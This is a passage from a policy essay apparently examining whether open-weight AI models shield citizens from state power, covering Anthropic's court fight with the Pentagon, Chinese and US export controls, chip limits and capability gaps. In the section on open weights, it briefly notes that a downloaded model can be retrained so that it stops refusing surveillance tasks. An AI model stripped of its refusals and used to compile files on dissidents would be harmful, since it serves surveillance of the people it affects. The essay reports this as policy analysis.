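| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it heard the case |
| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one |

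The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process before imposing the penalties. The government had first argued that Anthropic might use a back door to tamper with Claude once the military installed it, but by August it had retreated from that claim. Lin found that the company had no such access. She also pointed out that the department went on negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a security risk, and that by August it was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos.

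The D.C. Circuit judges approached the dispute differently from the start. In their April order, covered in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and sided with the military. Their September ruling turned on the wording of the law. The statute in Lin's case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks was manipulation, however good the company's reasons. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract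 dispute rather than Anthropic's public statements.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. National Law Review goes further and suggests that an ordinary software company might count as a risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. On that reading, the control that lets a company refuse an abusive government is also a legal ground for excluding the company from government work.

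Both rulings are in force. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader designation, while the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude from its own contracts under the other law (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

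Anthropic won its first injunction 23 days after the formal designation, and that win did not depend on how many people had AI on their own computers. It depended on the Constitution, a federal statute and a judge willing to apply them to the president. Two civil liberties groups, CDT and Jay Stanley's employer, the ACLU, sought to support the company in court with their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). But the courts were protecting the company's rights, and only indirectly those of the people the Pentagon might watch. Even Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and no ruling stops a more willing company from selling it the surveillance tools that Anthropic would not.

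The June order is a weaker example of courts acting as a check on the government. Anthropic complied with it the same day, and Fable 5 became available again because the company reached an agreement with the Commerce Department.

### Open weights cannot refuse anyone

Anthropic's refusal was less of an obstacle than the fight over it might suggest. Lin found that the restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude, so officials could have broken the agreement without the company noticing. Still, officials fought hard to remove the two clauses, which suggests they took the contract seriously. Claude's training was a second obstacle, since restrictions built into a model still work when the company isn't watching. The appeals court judges, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon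 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), noted that Anthropic admits it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop the model doing certain tasks.

An open-weight model presents a government with at most a weak version of each obstacle. The developer may forbid surveillance in the licence, but it can't monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy. It may also train the model to refuse surveillance requests, but an intelligence agency could retrain it, as Perplexity did with R1, so that it no longer refuses to compile files on dissidents. In a January memo, Hegseth told senior officials that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. A downloaded model whose licence permits military use fits that description well.

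States can often get what they want without open weights, though. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, mentions that the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI at about the time it broke with Anthropic. One company's refusal restrains a government only if the company's competitors refuse too, or if its model is so much better that switching to another would be a real loss. Anthropic seemed to have some leverage from having a better model. Hegseth had told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and his department kept negotiating after the break. Good open-weight models reduce this leverage, because a government that can't buy the best model can download one that is nearly as good.

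If a company publishes a model's weights, officials can't cut citizens off by ordering the company to switch the model off, but the company also can't deny the model to the state. Which protection matters more depends on whether the government still obeys the courts. A company's refusal is most useful against a government that does, because one that doesn't could seize the model or force the company to hand it over. Against a government that ignores the courts, a copy on a citizen's own computer is more useful, provided the citizen was able to get one.

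## Can a government stop people from getting open models?

A government that wanted to keep open-weight models from its citizens could target the copies people already have, the companies that host or use the models, or the developers who release new ones. Recalling existing copies is nearly impossible. Blocking hosts and business users is feasible wherever companies obey the law. Stopping new releases does the most damage over time, because existing copies become outdated and most of the leading open-weight models come from laboratories in one country, China.

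### Recalling copies

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a company, supplier or facility through which access must pass, and a personal computer is a poor one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns, nearly all of them weights), according to AKE's risk briefing *China* (2026). Compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, a model that size takes up about 1.4 terabytes and fits on a home hard drive. A 120-billion-parameter model would take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on a memory card.

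Police could look for known files by their digital fingerprints, but anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a model produces a new file with a new fingerprint. A law against possession would deter most businesses and many individuals. But police would have to search private devices one by one to enforce it, and they could not reach copies abroad.

The US government did not try to stop people from getting open models when it wrote export rules for weights in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations), but it exempted weights that a developer had already published. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most powerful published one, so each larger open release would have exempted more closed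 models. The government rescinded the rule four months later.

### Blocking hosts and business users

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all. It could make the largest ones hard to use, because people who have a copy may not have the hardware to run it. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes new laptops that can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters without a remote service. Kimi K3 is more than twenty times that size, so most people who want to use it have to rent access from a company with enough servers to run it.

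A large share of open-model use therefore goes through intermediaries. On 25 August 2026, open-weight models handled 54 percent of the text passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, which routes software developers' requests to many companies' models. The figure comes from *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, and covers only Vercel's customers. But a government could cut off all of those customers with one order to Vercel.

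In 2024, Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The law penalizes those companies, not users. Congress could write a similar law for Hugging Face and the cloud companies that host Chinese models. Hobbyists would keep trading copies through foreign sites and file-sharing networks. A newspaper, union or law firm probably wouldn't, because it has to worry about its lawyers, insurers and bank account. Those organizations are among the best placed to hold a government to account, so a ban that hobbyists could easily evade might still remove much of the protection open models offer against a power grab.

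### China's proposed export controls

The strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. Decisions in Beijing therefore affect what people everywhere can download. Chinese officials want both openness and security. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) recounts a Reuters report, published nine days before the speech, that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options for limiting foreign access to their best models, up to barring public release.

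On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of any large model that crosses one of three thresholds. Core technology includes the weights, the source code and methods for making training and inference more efficient.

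| Threshold | Chinese models it would cover |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None released by 20 October; the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least two trillion parameters | Four since mid-2024: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8 |
| A place in the world's top ten | Potentially many, since a high rank for performance, specialized skills, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency could each be enough |

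The parameter threshold matters because Chinese laboratories are short of chips. Many of them use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a very large network is used for each piece of text. Such a model takes fewer operations to train than its size suggests, so it can exceed two trillion parameters while staying far below 10^26 operations. Developers could avoid the parameter threshold by building slightly smaller models.

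The top-ten threshold is harder to plan around because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree. The threshold also adjusts as the technology improves, whereas a fixed number matters less as ordinary models grow past it or as developers learn to build capable models below it. If the ministries adopt the top-ten test, the open models most useful to people who distrust their governments will generally need permission to leave China.

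Under other parts of the draft, a model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" could not leave the country, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence, with some exceptions. The cyberspace regulator's definition of important data includes information whose leak might endanger social stability, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministries would also ban exports of AI for attacking critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems.

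### What the draft leaves open

The proposed controls would exempt weights and research that are already public, and would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson promised open-source releases immediate clearance upon filing. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. He thought the compliance work could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and the foreign cloud companies that host their models.

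The exemption for online services protects the kind of access that is less valuable to someone worried about state power, because the company in China still controls it. Having the weights would free the user from that company, but the ministries propose to require a license for them.

Part of the policy took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this interim system in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release.

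The public consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal told clients in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), its guide to the revision, that the new list was still a draft. The new registration requirement was already binding, but the firm warned companies not to treat the promised easing for open source as an exemption in force.

Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow of open models, though it isn't doing so. Automatic clearance is a small burden on developers. But once every major release has to pass through a government system, officials can stop one by refusing to clear it.

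### How the laboratories responded

ChinaTalk noted that because the draft exempts public weights, laboratories had a reason to rush to release their largest models before the rules became final. But some of the releases that followed were more cautious. In mid-November, the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so nobody could download the full version. In July, Alibaba had said it would publish the weights of a flagship, Qwen3.8-Max.

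Other companies changed what their models could do. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these changes to the proposed ban on exporting tools for cyberattacks. Xiaojian Li, the founder of an AI safety firm, told them that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, though no method eliminates the risk.

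The timing suggests that the government's proposal influenced the companies, but it doesn't prove it. Alibaba had kept earlier flagship models closed for commercial reasons, and a company that sells access to its best model loses revenue when it publishes the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expressed his own fear that models would soon be able to do real harm. Whatever the reason, the effect on users is the same, and a handful of companies can hold back their best models without a law forbidding their release.

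An August analysis in Tech Policy Press finds it unlikely that China will close its models to stop dissidents from using them. According to the analysis, officials are probably right to feel secure, because people in China must pass several layers of identity checks to get online and reach a large audience, and the models have some political controls built in. This counts against the argument that wide access restrains governments, since a one-party state let its companies publish some of the world's best models and apparently did not feel threatened at home.

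### Restricting open models from Washington

American politicians have considered blocking open models from abroad. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, which would have included open models. Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026, when, according to AKE, Washington debated whether to place restrictions on open-weight models like those on advanced chips. Twenty-five companies and groups published their letter against such restrictions that month.

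Some opponents of restrictions worry about state power as well as business. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models can help prevent a top-down approach in which the government could interfere with people's access to information. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, which Xu and a co-author wrote before K3's release, makes the more practical argument that limiting Chinese models would hurt American start-ups, which use them because they are cheap, while the rest of the world adopted the models anyway.

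Export controls on open models would require American developers to check who was downloading them. Just Security points out that this would destroy open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

The bill that made progress in Congress is milder. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, advanced in early September. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes it as a measure to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. According to Global Times, the bill would require regular public warnings about models from foreign adversaries. These warnings would not stop anyone from downloading the models, but they could make a hospital or bank reluctant to use them.

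### Chips as a chokepoint

The United States has more power over Chinese models before they are trained. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a flagship model, and many of the best come from the American company Nvidia. Earlier export controls had limited sales of these chips to China, so some Chinese laboratories rented them in data centres elsewhere. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres to supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

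Moonshot may suffer most. The company expected its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing, according to a person with knowledge of its operations quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

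American companies are also blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the blocking would affect smaller updates sooner, while the limits on computing power would greatly affect the large training runs behind flagship models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their Western competitors.

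The forecasts about individual models come from anonymous sources, and China may find substitutes. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than their rivals do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

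The US government aimed these rules at Chinese companies, but Americans who run Kimi at home will also have to wait longer for a better version, even though no law restricts what they may download. CEPA, a think tank, wants Washington to press its advantage in chipmaking to compete with China. A government that feared open models for worse reasons could use the same advantage, and citizens would find it difficult to challenge in court because doing so would not take away anything that already exists.

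### Are weights speech?

Americans could at least challenge a ban on publishing weights in court. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before publication. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether the amendment protects weights, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

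The closest precedents are about computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that his source code was speech and that the rule gave officials too much discretion without prompt review by a court. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before it did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a second appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

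Weights may be harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers read source code to learn how others solved a problem, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, which is much of what scientific publishing is for. Even if courts accept that weights are speech, the protection may be limited. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The government could defend a restriction on models that help with hacking in much the same way.

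The TikTok ruling gives the government some support for banning Chinese models, but perhaps less than it seems. The Supreme Court relied on the danger that TikTok would collect data about Americans for a foreign adversary. A Chinese model running on an offline computer sends no data to China, so the government would need a different reason to ban it.

### The right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, requires any state or local restriction on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test, known as strict scrutiny, when a law burdens a fundamental right, and governments usually lose under it. The act defines computational resources to include software and machine learning as well as hardware,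 so it should cover running an open model at home.

The act also lists interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, dealing with nuisances caused by data centres, and making sure critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so Montana could argue for others, such as preventing cyberattacks, though the restriction would still have to be narrow.

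The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has written one for a right to compute, with essentially the same test. New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution, where a later legislature could not repeal it by an ordinary vote.

Laws like Montana's limit only the state and its local governments. The federal government is more dangerous because it has the army, the intelligence agencies and power over chips, and its statutes and export controls override state law. None of these rights, including a First Amendment right to publish weights, would produce a new open model, because companies such as Alibaba and OpenAI could still keep their weights private whatever an American court decides.

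### Would every government close the supply?

Open models can protect people from a state only if some state allows new releases and some company chooses to make them. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but in two years it may be obsolete and the government may have a newer one, so the protection is weaker than advocates suggest.

Advocates can reply that the supply of open models stops only if every country able to build them stops releasing them, and rival governments have good reasons not to. According to the Jamestown Foundation, China publishes models because it cannot match American hardware, and developers around the world then improve them, which offsets some of the effect of US chip controls. If China stopped publishing models, American companies would have a chance to take over their users. In March 2026, Nvidia announced a coalition to develop open frontier models, with members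 including France's Mistral and India's Sarvam. Nvidia's commercial interest in open models should outlast any particular administration's interest in them.

At present, though, the supply of alternatives to Chinese models is unreliable. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* criticizes American open releases for being voluntary and one-off, and the leading laboratories for not publishing even their older models. It proposes giving laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Users would then depend less on the companies' goodwill but more on whoever ran the evaluations.

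The reply is more convincing for ordinary models than for the strongest ones. Governments can each restrict the most capable models without an agreement, because each has its own reasons to fear what those models can do. China's draft uses the same 10^26 threshold as the abandoned US rule, and China's Commerce Ministry said it had consulted international practice. If both countries restricted only their most capable models, smaller open models would keep appearing, and each government could truthfully say it supported open source.

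Rivalry also helps some citizens more than others. An American who fears the US government can use models from foreign companies it doesn't control, at least while those companies can get chips. A Chinese citizen who fears the Chinese government would want strong American open models, but the leading American laboratories publish few. In both cases the foreign government permits the releases for its own purposes and can stop allowing them when those purposes change.

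How much it would matter if a government stopped new releases depends on how quickly a power grab unfolds. In a sudden coup, people would still have the models they had already downloaded, so stopping new releases that week would make no difference. A leader who dismantled courts and elections over five or ten years would have time to cut off the supply at home and pressure suppliers abroad, while the copies people already had became outdated.

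## How does the AI people can own compare with the AI a state can command?

Even if new open-weight models keep appearing, a government can often use better ones. By most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The difference in hardware is much larger, and it determines how much work each side can get from its models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

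The research organization Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months.

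This method favors open models. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch found in a separate analysis that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the strict estimate than to the headline one.

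Epoch gives two reasons why even this may be too short. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. Second, closed laboratories do not always release their best models, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results. The second problem is worse for someone who fears the state, because officials may have access to unreleased models, such as those Anthropic has promised to show government evaluators early.

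The lag also depends on the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months in hacking. The institute first gave models 70 fairly short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

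AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model might stall either because it can't hack well enough or because it can't follow a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders.

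AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. They may not have got any closer since. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the newest model in the series, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of cyber skills. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so their figures don't show whether the lag grew between July and October.

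### What fits on a home computer

The strongest open-weight models are too big to run in most homes, so the lag is longer for people who want to depend on nobody else. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single top-of-the-line gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The lag was 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Epoch warned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use might be somewhat longer.

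The card's memory limits the size of these models. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, and a model compressed to four bits per parameter needs about 0.54 bytes for each. Epoch set aside about two gigabytes for the software and nearly seven for the working memory the model uses to keep track of text. That left room for a model of about 40 billion parameters.

Models that reason at length need more working memory. Epoch noted that some reasoning models already averaged 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. An answer that long would take up about 15 gigabytes. On Epoch's other assumptions, the largest model that fits on one card would then have only about 25 billion parameters. People with one card therefore have to trade model size against reasoning length, unless they accept slower answers or heavier compression.

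### Why a lag in months can hide a growing gap

A lag measured in months stays the same only on the calendar. Suppose that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every *D* months. If open-weight models trail by *L* months, the best closed model can complete tasks that are

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as long. Several estimates published in 2026 put *D* at about four months. At that pace a four-month lag is a factor of two, so if an open model can do a job that takes a person four hours, the best closed model can do one that takes eight. If progress sped up until task length doubled every two months, the same lag would be a factor of four, even though open developers were releasing their models no later than before.

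| Open-weight lag | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 2.2 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 8 times | 64 times |

The 12-month row roughly matches the position of someone with a single gaming card, using the longer end of Epoch's estimate. People in this position lose the most if progress accelerates.

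Real progress is also uneven, and a large jump at the frontier can widen the gap in capability without changing the measured lag. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used scores collected on 17 June 2026 from Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models on its own index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 60. Its release did not change the 3.4-month lag, which depends only on when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's level.

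The UK's AISI put GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind closed models, while CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called it "significantly less capable" on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Both assessments can be right, because the closed models had improved enormously in those months. In April, according to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. AISI also said that its comparison of GLM-5.2 with older models could not be used to predict when an open-weight model would match those two.

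Open developers can make jumps too. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July with a score of 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. That was about three points behind Fable 5, which had come out only weeks earlier. But when AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking ability, they found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. An open-weight model can therefore be nearly as good as the best closed one at ordinary work and still be far behind it at hacking, which would matter in a conflict with a state.

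### Equal weights do not give equal power

A government that ran the same model as its citizens could use its extra hardware to run many copies at once, each working on a different file. It could also spread a copy across several chips to get answers sooner, or let the model work on each problem for longer, which often improves the result.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explores what would happen if developers came to rely on models thinking longer about each task, which takes more inference compute. Until recently, developers improved models mostly by spending more compute on pre-training, the first stage of training. The developer paid for that once, and every user benefited. When a model needs a lot of inference to reach its best results, users have to pay for it on every task. Free weights are then worth less, because they save users only the cost of training.

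Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as multiplying its pre-training compute by 10^0.7, or about five. Under this rule, if a government used a thousand times as much inference compute on a question as a citizen did, its answer would be like that of a model trained with more than a hundred times as much compute. This probably overstates the government's advantage, since Ord also noted that many methods of using more inference compute stop helping after a certain point. But developers were pushing that point further away. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

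*Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways to use the extra computation, such as generating many answers to the same question, reasoning for longer, and combining the output of several models. It reports that these sometimes take about as much compute as a small training run. According to Ord, extra inference helps most on problems where someone can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and on those that take people a long time. Finding a way into a computer system fits both descriptions, because it takes people a long time and they can test whether an attack works.

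Extra thinking limits a state too, because it uses hardware that could run more copies of the model. If each task takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can work on only a hundredth as many tasks at once. A security service could use its chips to watch everybody with a quick, shallow model or to study a few people very thoroughly, but it would need more chips to do both.

Ord's argument about open weights assumed that larger training runs had mostly stopped producing gains, and that assumption has not held. Published weights still save their users the enormous expense of training. By October 2025, Ord had softened his claim, writing in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the shift to inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open-weight models. He made an exception for people who want high performance on only a few tasks. He was thinking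 of someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, but the exception applies equally to a lawyer who uses a week of computing on one appeal. An individual who can't match a state across thousands of tasks might still come close on one.

Lower prices help citizens a little. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, processing 100 million tokens in one of its simulated attacks cost roughly $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A citizen who rents computing from a host can therefore afford many more attempts with an open-weight model than with a closed one. But a state can run the cheap models too, and it has far more money.

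### A household and a data centre

Kimi K3 is much easier to own than to run. Its 1.4 terabytes of weights fit on a home hard drive, but holding them in the memory of 32-gigabyte gaming cards would take 44 cards (1,400 ÷ 32). At Epoch's 2025 price, the cards would cost up to $110,000, not including the computers to put them in, and they would have almost no space left for working memory. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, says Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for serving the model to customers.

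According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical summary of the model, K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters per token, so an owner could keep the weights on a drive and load parts as needed. But at four bits each, those parameters take up 52 gigabytes. A fast home drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take about five seconds to load them all for each token, so an answer of 20,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, would take more than a day. Keeping often-used parts in memory would speed this up, but the setup would still be useful mainly in an emergency, and few people would want to work with it every day.

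Organizations have better options than households. Thunder Compute says no single server can run K3, but Moonshot's summary in a catalogue for Dell customers lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Eight of these chips have about two terabytes of memory in total, enough for the weights with some left over. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the server would cost hundreds of thousands. A university, a large newspaper or a national trade union could afford that, and its members could share the machine.

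A state can command far more computing power than a person can own. Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee owned by SpaceX, is the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its capacity was about 946 megawatts in September 2026. A home computer with one powerful gaming card draws roughly one kilowatt under heavy load, so Colossus 2 can draw as much power as about 946,000 of them.

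Electricity is only a rough measure of computing, and it probably makes home computers look more capable than they are. Chips in a data centre have fast connections to one another, so together they can run a model too large for any one of them and serve many users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the amount of consumer hardware a household might own cannot run frontier models efficiently at large scale, and that serving thousands of users takes thousands of specialized chips. A million households also would not normally devote their computers to one purpose.

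The gap also widens for anyone who doesn't keep buying hardware. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year. Data centres keep adding new chips, while a family that bought a gaming card last year still has the same card.

Not every state has access to a data centre as large as Colossus 2. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. That site is only part of China's supply, but smaller and poorer countries have far less capacity than China. A government without large data centres would have to rent capacity abroad, where another government could interrupt it, much as the US government is now restricting Chinese laboratories' use of overseas chips.

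### Who owns the compute?

Companies own most AI compute, although critics of decentralized access often say that states would keep a decisive advantage in it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large clusters of AI chips built from 2019 to 2025. Companies' share of the total computing power in the data rose from about 40 percent to about 80 percent over that period, while the share of governments and universities fell. The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and secret government clusters would be among the hardest to find. Still, no publicly known government cluster comes close to the largest private ones.

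A government therefore needs a way to use machines it doesn't own. The easiest way is a contract, but the company has to agree and can set terms, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

If a company won't agree, the government may be able to compel it by law. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies put government orders for national defence ahead of other customers' orders. Hegseth threatened to invoke this law against Anthropic. It is much less clear how far the act lets officials demand changes to a product, and a company could ask a court to decide. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support intelligence work, and companies there have no independent courts where they can challenge such demands.

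As a last resort, a government can try to seize data centres. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so, and the government gave the mills back. A ruler who ignored the courts could send soldiers to a data centre, but they wouldn't know how to run it. The ruler would still need engineers willing to work there and people willing to provide passwords, spare parts and electricity.

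Private ownership makes the state's advantage depend on cooperation that owners or staff could refuse, but that advantage can still be large. A government that obtained one percent of Colossus 2 would have a power supply equal to that of 9,460 home machines, all in one place and under one command.

The same powers could also reduce citizens' access to AI. Those who rent K3 from a host depend on commercial data centres. When a government orders a data centre to put government work first, other customers must wait or go elsewhere. Someone who runs a model on a home computer avoids this, but has to use a much smaller model or a very slow one.

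### Can people train a model together over the internet?

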